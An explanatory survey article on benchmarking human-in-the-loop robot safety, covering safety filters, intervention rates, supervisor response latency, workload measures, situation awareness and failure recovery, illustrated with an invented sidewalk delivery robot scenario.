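# Benchmarks for human-in-the-loop safety: measuring intervention, response latency, workload and failure recovery

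## Human supervisors and automatic safeguards in safe control

In human-in-the-loop safety, an algorithm and a person who can step in both help keep a machine out of danger. The underlying engineering problem is safe control, which means choosing the machine's actions so that it never enters a defined set of failure states, such as a collision. A safeguard is anything that can block, change or replace an action to prevent a failure. An algorithmic safeguard, such as an automatic brake, runs without a person, while a hybrid safeguard involves both an algorithm and a person. That person is the supervisor, who watches the machine or responds to its requests for help, and who can take over, correct its actions or veto them.

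Whether such an arrangement works depends largely on how often the supervisor or a safeguard intervenes, how fast the supervisor responds, how much work this requires of them, and whether the machine returns to a safe state and to useful work after a failure.

### One hazard, from start to recovery

Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient case because intervention, response latency, workload and failure recovery all come up within a minute. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report of a US company that had over 2,000 such robots at the end of 2025, describes how the robots and staff divide the work. The robots drive themselves in some environments, so one remote supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Supervisors follow the fleet over video and help at street crossings or when a robot can't get past something. An automatic brake should override any supervisor's command that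 would put the robot at risk of a collision. If a robot has a flat battery or is damaged, a team member goes out to fetch or repair it.

In an invented example, a similar robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². A van backs out of a driveway and blocks the sidewalk, leaving 5 m of free space ahead of the robot, not counting a half-metre cushion that the robot must stay out of. The robot needs 1 m to stop, so it can cover the other 4 m before it has to brake, which takes 2 seconds. Those 2 seconds are the time budget, the time between the start of the hazard and the last moment at which a failure can still be prevented.

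Suppose the robot's driving software misreads the van and keeps going. At 2 seconds the safety filter brakes. This algorithm checks each action the driving software proposes and alters it if it would make a later failure unavoidable. Its braking is the first intervention. At 3 seconds the robot stands still and sends a request for help. The supervisor has three other robots on her screen, and her takeover, the second intervention, takes effect at 9 seconds. Her response latency is 9 seconds from the start of the hazard, or 6 seconds from the request. Her first command would send the robot behind the van, which is still moving, so the filter blocks it. She waits for the van to leave, then steers the robot back onto its path, and at 40 seconds it resumes the delivery. Failure recovery takes 37 seconds from the stop. The episode occupies the supervisor for 31 seconds, one crude measure of workload,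 and leaves her less attention for the other three robots.

If the supervisor had been the only safeguard and had still taken 9 seconds to respond, the robot would have needed 19 m of free space, because it would have travelled 18 m while waiting for her and another 1 m while braking.

Accounts of real events tend to leave out more measurements. On December 27, 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve robot that had just reached the curb, backed up and set off toward the ramp. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, the robotaxi braked hard and made contact at 4 mph, and the two machines stood locked for a minute before driving away. A crash report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, appears to cover the same event and describes the robot as crossing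 against a steady red hand signal. The minute gives a rough recovery time, but TechCrunch could not establish whether anyone had helped to free the machines, and its account does not include response latency or the supervisor's workload.

Field and shop staff also do some of the work of keeping robots running. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026) follows field staff who clean and charge robots and rescue those that get stuck or fall over. Serve's chief executive expects such jobs to grow with the fleet. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in which shop staff acknowledged arrival alerts, typed in preparation times, loaded the robots and fixed problems. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up. If a benchmark measures only the remote supervisor's workload, the figure may be low because work has moved to other staff.

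### States from which failure is still avoidable

The filter in the example had to brake while there was still a metre of free space, because a safeguard that waits for the failure itself acts too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem is that an action which breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a catastrophe later.

Control engineers write this down as follows. The state $x_t$ is everything about the machine and its surroundings that matters at time step $t$. For the invented robot two numbers will do, the free space $d$ and the speed $v$. The action $u_t$ is what the machine does next, here its acceleration. A model $f$ gives the next state:

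$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that count as failures. A margin function $g$ satisfies $g(x) < 0$ inside the failure set and $g(x) \geq 0$ outside it. For the robot, $g$ is $d$.

The safe set is smaller than "everything outside the failure set". It holds only those states from which some way of acting keeps the machine out of $\mathcal{F}$ indefinitely. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, define the largest such set through a value function $V$:

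$$V(x) = \min\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \,\}$$

In words, the value of a state is either its own margin now or the best value the machine can reach in the next step, whichever is lower. It comes out as the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it does its best from here on. The safe set is all states with $V(x) \geq 0$. For a robot that can only brake in a straight line, with maximum braking $b$, the value is the free space minus the stopping distance:

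$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

$V$ is 2 m when the robot is moving at 2 m/s with 3 m free. With 0.8 m free at the same speed, $V$ is −0.2 m, so the robot can no longer stay out of the cushion, although it has touched nothing yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) calls a robot in such a state "doomed". Braking distance rises steeply with speed, and at 11 mph, the top speed that Serve Robotics gives for its newest model, the same brakes would need about 6 m.

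This set depends on the manoeuvres the designer allows, which affects everything a test of safeguards can show. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares three fallbacks for a simple simulated vehicle moving at 2 m/s: stopping, swerving one way and swerving the other. Each fallback certifies only the states in which it works, so replacing the stop with a swerve gains some states and loses others. The paper's method tries several fallbacks in parallel and accepts a state if any of them works.

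The safe set also depends on the model being accurate. If the pavement is wet and the invented robot can brake at only 1 m/s², its stopping distance is 2 m. A filter that still assumes 1 m will brake too late, and the robot will enter the cushion at about 1.4 m/s. Such model errors are one of the better reasons for keeping a human supervisor, but only if the supervisor can see that the pavement is wet.

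For simple machines, engineers can calculate $V$ on a grid of states, a technique called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so for complicated machines they train a neural network to approximate $V$. The filter is then only as reliable as that approximation.

### Two ways to step in

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a fallback policy that keeps the machine in the safe set, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme that changes the action if it isn't. Filters differ most visibly in the intervention scheme.

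The simpler scheme is a switch. While $V(x) > 0$, the filter passes the proposed action through unchanged. At the boundary, $V(x) = 0$, it discards that action and applies the fallback. In the sidewalk example, this meant full speed down to 1 m of free space, then full braking. Switching leaves the driver, human or software, the most freedom, but the machine jolts when the fallback takes over. Wang and colleagues also warn that the control can chatter if the driver keeps pushing the machine back toward the boundary.

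The alternative makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. It uses a control barrier function $h$, a function that is zero or positive on a safe set and can't fall too quickly. Out of all available actions the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action $u^{\text{task}}$ that satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1-\alpha)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1$$

The safety margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) put conditions of this kind into a real-time optimiser and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

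Suppose the invented robot's filter uses the $V$ above as $h$, checks ten times a second, and has $\alpha = 0.05$. With 3 m free at 2 m/s, the margin is 2 m, so it may shrink by 0.1 m in the next step. Driving on at constant speed would shrink it by 0.2 m. The closest permitted action is a deceleration of just under 1 m/s², about half of full braking, at a point where the switch would not yet have intervened. This filter starts to slow the robot almost as soon as the van appears. Both filters prevent the collision, but the switch produces a single hard intervention lasting a second, while this filter produces a mild one lasting nearly the whole approach. The number of interventions or the share of time under intervention alone therefore doesn't show much about which is the better safeguard.

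Barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated machines, and according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) they generally cover only part of the true safe set, so the filter restricts the machine in some states where it doesn't need to. More important for human supervision, the same paper notes that a safety filter is independent of whatever proposes the action. In the formulas, $u^{\text{task}}$ can come from a planner, a neural network or a human driver. Oh and colleagues built their filter for human drivers and tested it with 83 people in a racing simulator.

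### What the person does, and who overrides whom

In the most demanding form of supervision, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. This is mostly a way to train or test a machine. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes experts who disallow certain actions while a system learns by trial and error. Approving every action is impractical if a machine makes ten decisions a second. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) consider the labour of human intervention during learning prohibitive in complex real-world applications.

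More commonly, the machine acts while a person watches, ready to take over. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) gives the example of an operator who monitored several robots in a shopping mall and took direct control in rare cases, when a customer asked something unexpected or an obstacle was missing from the robot's model. This depends on the person noticing the problem. In a third arrangement, the machine detects the problem and alerts the person. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) finds that people who supervise robots remotely use both patterns, continuously monitoring camera feeds and responding to alerts ("manage-by-exception"). Alerts make it feasible to supervise more robots, but they only help with problems that the machine detects, and the supervisor arrives without having seen what led up to the problem.

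Finally, the person may drive while an algorithm provides the safeguard. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* describes a vehicle whose operators had full control in benign situations, and an onboard safeguarding system modified or overrode their commands in hazardous ones.

A single delivery can pass through several of these roles, and companies change them between product generations. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics is moving from remote human drivers to a robot it calls fully autonomous. Intervention figures from before and after such a change would describe different human roles, even under the same brand name.

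Either the person or the machine can therefore override the other. Frequent takeovers by supervisors may point to weak driving software or nervous supervisors. Frequent overrides of supervisors may point to poor commands, a lagging video feed or a filter that intervenes too readily. A report that gives only a total, such as "12 interventions", mixes facts about the machine with facts about the person. A system also needs a rule for which has final authority. Serve Robotics lets the brake override the supervisor, and argues that robots relying primarily on human oversight can't reach the highest levels of safety because people make errors. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but a good benchmark could test it.

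### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark fixes the tasks, rules and measures, and includes baselines, which are results from known methods to compare with those of a new one. The case studies by Wang and colleagues are a clear example that uses only software. In one, a simulated car has to stay on a race track inside an area of 6 by 4 m, at speeds between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Every filter corrects the same driving controller, and the score covers both the car's safety and its progress, because a filter that never let the car move would do very well on collisions. The dynamics are deterministic, so anyone with the same code and starting state should get the same run. Training a neural filter twice may produce two different filters, but researchers can save and share both.

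Measured intervention rates and recovery times can depend on the supervisor's expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into obstacles. Experts then consistently guided it away from the points of failure. Novices and intermediates often misplaced waypoints, which caused detours and slow recovery. Intervention timing also varied strongly with the scenario. A laboratory that recruits students and one that recruits working operators could therefore get different but valid results for the same robot with the same safeguard.

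Part of this is a matter of money and patience, since researchers can recruit more people, record their experience and train them all in the same way. Other parts are harder to fix. People learn, so a participant who has met the reversing van in one condition of an experiment will be looking out for it in the next. They also adapt to the robot. Gu and colleagues point to experiments in which human feedback and the robot's behaviour influenced each other, contrary to the common assumption that the feedback is independent of what the robot currently does. If that holds for supervisors, researchers can't record their responses once and replay them against every new safeguard, as they could with a set of road scenes. A supervisor who has learned that the filter always brakes in time may reasonably watch the other three robots instead, and her recorded latencies would then be misleading for a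 robot with a weaker filter.

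## How intervention, latency, workload and recovery are defined and measured

Two laboratories could test the same robot with the same supervisors and publish different numbers, because terms like "intervention" and "latency" leave open what to count and when to start timing. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, criticises an earlier evaluation framework for listing trust and situation awareness among its measures without giving a formula or method for either. By contrast, intervention, latency, workload and recovery each have several formulas, and the choice among them can change which system ranks higher.

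### Interventions by number, time and size

In an invented test, two delivery robots each drive for 600 seconds while a supervisor watches. She takes over Robot A six times, for 5 seconds each, and Robot B twice, for 30 seconds each. With $n$ takeovers of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ in a test of length $T$, the two usual intervention rates are

$$r_{\text{count}} = \frac{n}{T}, \qquad r_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

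| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 6 | 2 |
| Takeovers per hour | 36 | 12 |
| Time under takeover | 30 s | 60 s |
| Share of time under takeover | 5% | 10% |

Robot B has a third as many takeovers as Robot A but spends twice as long under takeover, so it ranks better by count and worse by time. Which ranking matters depends on the burden of each interruption, which neither rate measures. Suppose the supervisor needs $c$ extra seconds per takeover to work out where the robot is and what it was doing. Robot A then takes up $6(5+c)$ seconds of her time and Robot B takes up $2(30+c)$. The two are equal at $c = 7.5$ seconds. Above that, Robot A takes up more of her time, even though its share of time under takeover is half as large.

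Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) report both rates and the total duration in *I3L*. Their operators watched robots do household tasks, such as packing books, and took over when the robot was about to fail. The researchers then retrained the robot on the corrections. Over four rounds, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of frames under takeover by 69.5% and the time under takeover per episode by 72.0%. Because the time fell more than the number of takeovers, the average takeover probably also became shorter, by about a quarter, though averages over eight different tasks allow only a rough calculation.

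Small technical choices affect such figures. On the single-arm robot in these experiments, the operator keeps control for half a second after letting go, so every takeover lasts at least that long and two quick touches can merge into one. In the paper's curves of intervention during a task, takeovers shorter than 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames per second) don't count as interventions, although their frames stay in the denominator. The curves would therefore show very little intervention by an operator who corrects the robot with frequent brief nudges.

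Papers also differ in how they average intervention rates. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) computes the share of time steps under intervention in each episode and then averages over episodes. *UniIntervene* (2026) divides all intervention steps by all robot steps. The results agree if every episode has the same length, but can differ otherwise. For example, if a person takes over for 50 seconds of a 100-second episode and for none of a 900-second episode, the average of the episode shares is 25% and the pooled share is 5%. The two papers also count different events. *UniIntervene* counts steps in which a person steers the robot, whereas the formula in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* includes moments when the machine stops itself or asks for help. The rate from that formula therefore depends largely on the machine's threshold for asking, so the paper recommends publishing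 the details of the detector alongside the rate.

Text-based tasks may have no useful measure of time. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents built on language models together with simulated humans, and measures the human's share of the interaction steps. For the same model, research tasks and level of human involvement, this share is 19.9% in the main results but about 7% in the comparison of involvement levels. The paper uses slightly different names for the measure in the two places, so the figures may reflect different ways of counting steps.

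Intervention rates also depend on the operator and the instructions. On one mug-hanging task, Ai and colleagues had three operators each train a robot over several rounds. After the first round, the robots were under takeover for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators written rules: they take over completely for the first three to five episodes, later let the robot explore until time runs out when it goes badly wrong, and do the whole task themselves after five failures in a row. These rules may well be good for training a robot, but they partly determine the intervention rate.

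None of this covers how much an intervention changes. In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, where the safety filter intervenes on a human driver, the size of the change at time $t$ is the distance between the driver's input and the input that reaches the car:

$$\text{I.M.}(t) = \lVert u_t^{\text{human}} - u_t^{\text{applied}} \rVert_2$$

Their smooth filter was active for more of the driving time than a last-moment switch (30.3% versus 19.7%) but made smaller changes on average (0.184 versus 0.305). Active time alone would suggest that the switch leaves the driver more freedom, but drivers reported a significantly stronger sense of control with the smooth filter. If those averages cover only the moments when a filter was active, the two filters changed almost the same total amount of input (0.056 and 0.060 per time step) but spread it out differently. The average size of change also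 depends on how the researchers scale steering and pedal movements before adding them up, so a value from a racing car can't be applied to a delivery robot.

### Needed, needless and missed interventions

All the rates so far give the same credit to a supervisor who prevents a crash and to one who grabs the controls for no reason. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates them. An intervention in response to a real hazard is a hit, and one without a hazard is a false alarm. A hazard without an intervention is a miss, and leaving the robot alone when nothing is wrong is a correct rejection. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) writes out the two rates with their separate denominators, which for supervision become

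$$H = \frac{\text{hazards with an intervention}}{\text{all hazards}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{harmless events with an intervention}}{\text{all harmless events}}$$

The hit rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejects everything will detect every error. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), participants judged whether a robot arm's planned motion would cause a collision. Someone who always answered yes would have scored many hits and just as many false alarms. How much false alarms matter depends on the job. The paper treats them as a problem because they would slow down people who work alongside the robot.

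Two further numbers separate skill from caution. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe ones, computes them as

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad \beta = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]\; d'\right)$$

$Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a person tells hazards from harmless events, and the bias $\beta$ measures how much evidence they need before acting. A $\beta$ below 1 means they intervene readily, and one above 1 means they hold back.

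In another invented example, researchers show two supervisors 40 seeded hazards and 60 harmless events. Ana intervenes in 36 of the hazards and 6 of the harmless events, and Ben intervenes in 39 and 18. Ana's $d'$ is 2.56 and Ben's is 2.48, so they tell hazards apart about equally well. Their biases are 1.0 and 0.17. Ben catches three more hazards because he intervenes more readily, which also produces twelve more false alarms. His policy is probably better if a missed hazard could kill someone, but crediting his video display or training for the extra hits would be a mistake.

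The best bias depends on how common hazards are and on what each outcome is worth. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this part of the theory, whose standard formula is

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{1-P_S}{P_S} \cdot \frac{V_{TN} - V_{FP}}{V_{TP} - V_{FN}}$$

Here $P_S$ is the probability that an event is a hazard, and the $V$ terms are the values of a correct rejection, a false alarm, a hit and a miss, in that order. In the test above, 40 of 100 events were hazards, so the first fraction is 1.5. On a street where one event in 100 is a hazard, it is 99. A sensible supervisor should therefore require far more evidence before intervening on the street than in the laboratory, and a test with many hazards is likely to overstate the hit rate on the street. Even if Ana kept her laboratory rates on that street, she would make 9 needed interventions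 and 99 needless ones in 1,000 events, so the proportion of her interventions that were needed would fall from 86% to 8%.

An automatic alarm also changes the calculation, because a hazard is more likely after an alarm and less likely after silence. A supervisor with a good alarm should react quickly when it sounds and otherwise hold back, but holding back is the wrong response when the alarm misses a hazard. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the person and the machine separate sensitivities. An evaluation of a hybrid safeguard needs at least this separation, because a joint hit rate of 95% could come from an excellent alarm and a supervisor who adds nothing.

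Because $Z(1)$ is infinite, the hazard-recognition study replaces a rate of 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. A supervisor who catches all of 40 hazards then gets $Z(H) = 2.24$, while one who catches all of 10 gets 1.64. Two laboratories may therefore report different values of $d'$ partly because they ran different numbers of trials.

The theory fits supervision less well than it fits sorting pictures. Someone who watches a robot for an hour doesn't make a countable number of decisions to leave it alone, so $F$ has no natural denominator. Researchers have to create one, either by dividing the hour into windows or by planting harmless events that look like hazards. It's also hard to tell whether an intervention was needed, because no one sees what the robot would have done without it. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same state and let the robot continue.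 On a real machine, they could check whether the robot's proposed action would have taken it outside the safe set, but this check is only as reliable as the model used to define that set.

Supervisors may also step in for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot during training and found that they tended to intervene when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by how well the task was expected to go after each action. A supervisor who scores a hit has therefore stepped in at the right moment but may still have done the wrong thing.

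Plain accuracy, the proportion of all moments judged correctly, can be misleadingly high when most moments involve no intervention. In the user study of *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30–40% of the time, so a model that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 60–70% of the time. If one event in 100 is a hazard, a supervisor who never intervenes is 99% accurate despite missing the hazard.

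### Seven stages of response latency

Response latency is a sum of stages, and most published figures cover only some of them. The supervisor's 9 seconds in the invented sidewalk example might break down as follows:

| Stage | Time | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| Machine detection | 2.0 s | The safety filter starts to brake |
| Alert | 1.0 s | The request appears on the supervisor's screen |
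| Noticing | 2.0 s | Her eyes reach the robot's video |
| Understanding | 2.5 s | Nothing visible |
| Deciding | 0.5 s | Nothing visible |
| Acting | 0.5 s | She moves the controls |
| Taking effect | 0.5 s | The robot carries out her command |

The breakdown helps to decide what to improve. A faster network could save at most half a second here, while a display that made the van easier to recognise might save two seconds. An ordinary log doesn't record when the operator understands the situation or decides what to do, and even measuring when they notice it requires an eye tracker.

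Studies of partly automated cars, which ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits, define takeover time differently. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* measures it from the car's request to the driver's first active input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* also starts at the request, but measures until the driver has pushed a pedal past 10% of its range or turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* calls the time from request to control "takeover reaction time" and uses "takeover time" for the time from the driver's takeover to the collision. A long takeover time is bad under the usual definition but good under this one, so pooling results by name would produce meaningless figures.

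All of these clocks can also stop before the action takes full effect. On the two-armed robot of Ai and colleagues, commands shift gradually from the robot's to the operator's over the 2 seconds after a takeover. A clock that stops at the operator's first touch would miss those 2 seconds, which would be enough to use up the invented delivery robot's entire time budget. Perhaps unsurprisingly, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover research, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and no agreed value for general use.

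For safety, the typical response matters less than the slow ones. If $L$ is the latency and $B$ the time budget, both from the start of the hazard, the person is too late with probability

$$P(\text{too late}) = P(L > B)$$

A useful report gives high percentiles of latency and the proportion of responses that exceed the time budget, because a display with a better median can still produce more late responses. For example, if operators had 8 seconds to respond, a warning display with a median latency of 4 seconds and 2% of responses over 8 seconds would lead to a fifth as many failures as one with a median of 3 seconds and 10% over. Real latencies also include some very slow responses. In the gender study, the mean takeover time was 3.98 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.85, but the slowest driver needed 16.30 seconds. That is more than six standard deviations above the mean, which would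 almost never happen if the times were normally distributed. Measuring such rare responses takes many trials. If one response in 100 is dangerously slow, a test with 50 requests has a 60% chance of containing none.

Some people never respond at all. They have no latency to report, so it's easy to drop them, and the average then leaves out the worst cases. Statisticians call such observations censored. *Survival analysis of parking duration in urban commercial areas* explains the term as covering cases in which the event doesn't happen within the observation window, or in which the researchers lose sight of the subject. *Integrating survival analysis and machine learning for modeling overtaking duration* deals with the same problem for cars that were still overtaking when they left a drone's view. It keeps them in the data as lasting at least as long as the drone saw them. The tool is the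 survival function $S(t)$, the probability that the event has not yet happened at time $t$. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier formula:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each time $t_i$ when someone responds, $d_i$ is the number of responses and $n_i$ is the number of people still being timed just before $t_i$.

Suppose ten supervisors each receive one request. Seven respond, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds. The automatic brake ends one trial at 4.5 seconds, before the eighth supervisor responds, and the other two have still not responded after 20 seconds. Among the seven who responded, the median is 4 seconds and one in seven (14%) took longer than 6. The Kaplan–Meier formula, applied to all ten, gives a median of 5 seconds and a 36% chance of taking longer than 6. If the time budget is 6 seconds, analysing only those who responded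 would understate the risk of a late response by more than half.

The formula assumes that the trials that ended early were otherwise like the rest. This is doubtful for a hybrid safeguard because the brake engages when the hazard is close and nobody has acted. It may therefore cut short the trials in which the supervisor would have responded slowly. Researchers can check this in a simulator by switching the brake off.

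### Ratings, second tasks and body signals

Researchers agree even less about workload, partly because it has no event to time. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, a study of pilots who work with drones, lists three definitions: the processing capacity a system demands, the difference between a person's total and available capacity, and the extent to which one task reduces the capacity left for another.

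The most common instrument is a questionnaire. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, originated at NASA's Ames Research Center and was meant for aviation. After finishing a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), and then their own performance, effort and frustration. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, which applies it to patient monitoring, describes two ways to score the answers. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings $r_k$. For the weighted score, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If $w_k$ is the number of times they picked scale $k$, the scores are

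$$\text{raw} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} r_k, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, r_k$$

The raw and weighted scores can differ considerably for someone who sits at a screen. A hypothetical supervisor rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, temporal demand 70, performance 40, effort 60 and frustration 40, which gives a raw score of 50. In the pairwise comparisons, she picks mental demand five times, temporal demand four times, effort three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never. Her weighted score is 65, mostly because her low rating for physical demand no longer counts.

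No one knows whether a workload score of 50 or 65 is too high. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* sets the threshold for high workload among nurses at 65, while *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* classifies scores from 50 to 79 as high. The threshold of 65 comes from the average score in earlier research on nurses, so it separates busier nurses from less busy ones. It has no known connection to the workload at which people start to make mistakes.

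The performance scale is easy to misread because it runs from perfect at the low end to failure at the high end. A participant who reads it backwards and enters 90 instead of 10 for a job well done raises the raw score by 13 points.

The questionnaire is reasonably reliable. *Usability and Vibration Analysis of a Low-Profile Automatic Powered Wheelchair* cites a correlation of 0.77 between repeated measurements, and *The influencing factors of nurses' job engagement in tertiary, A grade hospitals* cites 0.806 for a version adapted for nurses. Many papers report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the separate questions correlate. It was 0.707 when researchers developed the nurse version and 0.847 for the Persian translation in *Mental Workload and Job Satisfaction in Healthcare Workers*. But a high alpha isn't obviously desirable when the six scales are supposed to pick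 up different sources of workload. A stable average also gives little information about timing, because the supervisor fills in the form only once, at the end. Ten minutes of boredom with one frantic minute in the middle may produce a moderate score.

The second-task method gives a reading during the work itself, and follows from the idea that one task leaves less capacity for another. While supervising, the person also has to do something simple, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If they take 0.4 seconds when they have nothing else to do and 0.7 seconds while supervising, the slowdown is

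$$\frac{0.7 - 0.4}{0.4} = 75\%$$

A secondary task adds to the operator's workload. People may also neglect the robot to do well on the secondary task, and an auditory task can miss visual overload. In fleet supervision, the other robots already provide a more natural second task. Researchers could measure how much longer a request from one robot waits while the supervisor is busy with another.

Physiological signals can be recorded without interrupting the person. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* covers 78 such measures. Heart and circulation measures had a significant association with workload in 76% of cases, eye movement measures in 67% and brain activity measures in 73%. About a quarter to a third of published tests therefore found no significant association, and unpublished ones may well have done worse. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology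 and eye-related measures* reports no clearly best signal, and notes that one earlier review recommended heart rate variability while another found plain heart rate relatively reliable.

Interpretation is the bigger problem. According to *Human Mental Workload*, heart measures only work if physical effort stays roughly constant, and *Mental workload and driving* adds that emotional state also disturbs them. Pupil size also depends on light. When a van suddenly backs out in front of a robot, the supervisor's heart rate may jump because she is startled, before she has done any mental work.

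The instruments sometimes disagree. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* used both skin conductance and a surgical version of the NASA-TLX. Correlations between the two ranged from −0.061 to 0.351, and none was statistically significant. One explanation is that skin conductance mainly reflects stress rather than demand. Another is that people rate a whole session from memory, while the sensor records continuously. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* considers heart measures and ratings a robust combination in real workplaces. That seems right, but researchers who collect both should say beforehand which one they will rely on if the two conflict, so that they can't later pick whichever favours their system.

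The crudest measure, time occupied, is also the easiest to compare:

$$U = \frac{t_{\text{watching}} + t_{\text{orienting}} + t_{\text{intervening}}}{t_{\text{shift}}}$$

Most robotics papers report only the last term of the numerator. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their 72% drop covers only active takeovers and that the operators kept watching the whole time. In the 600-second example, takeovers occupied the supervisor for 5% of the time with Robot A and 10% with Robot B, but if she could never look away, she was occupied 100% of the time with either robot.

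### Low workload and situation awareness

A low workload score may mean that the safeguard has made the job easier, or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, researchers measure situation awareness, usually defined as perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found 38 instruments for it across 14 systematic reviews. They tentatively recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

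In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments and asks the supervisor questions with right and wrong answers. For the sidewalk robot, the questions might be where the van is, whether it's moving, and whether the robot will get past if it continues. Experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answers. The score is the proportion of correct answers, preferably calculated separately for perception, understanding and prediction, since a supervisor can see the van and still misjudge where it's going.

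According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Psychologists call this "sensitivity", a term also used for $d'$, but the two measures are unrelated. The rates are high, but a study counts as a success when its result matches the hypothesis, and some of the hypotheses may have been false. There is little evidence on reliability. One review of five studies found relevant evidence in only two, and in a study of nursing students alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723.

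The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks its questions while the task continues. This makes it attractive outside the laboratory, since *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* observes that interruptions are a problem in real traffic. However, SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. People can postpone a question until a quiet moment, so SPAM tends to miss busy periods. In 6 of 15 studies, it also harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found them.

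Asking supervisors how aware they were is easy but doesn't seem to work. Most studies found no significant correlation between self-ratings and scores on the probe questions. Self-ratings do correlate with NASA-TLX scores and with confidence, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a success. A benchmark that used both the NASA-TLX and a self-rating of awareness might therefore measure much the same thing twice.

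Workload and SAGAT scores are more informative together than separately. If a new safety filter lowers workload and supervisors still answer the probe questions correctly, it has made the job easier. If workload falls but their answers get worse, they are probably relying on the filter to do the job. This may not show up in the number of failures until a hazard occurs that the filter can't handle.

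### What counts as recovery, and out of how many failures

For recovery, the simplest measure is the proportion of failures from which the system recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{failures with recovery}}{\text{all failures}}$$

The numerator depends on what counts as recovery. The invented delivery robot was safe as soon as it stood still, but needed another 37 seconds to resume useful work. Time to recover needs the same treatment as latency when some cases have no recorded end, for instance when a technician has to fetch the robot after the recording has stopped.

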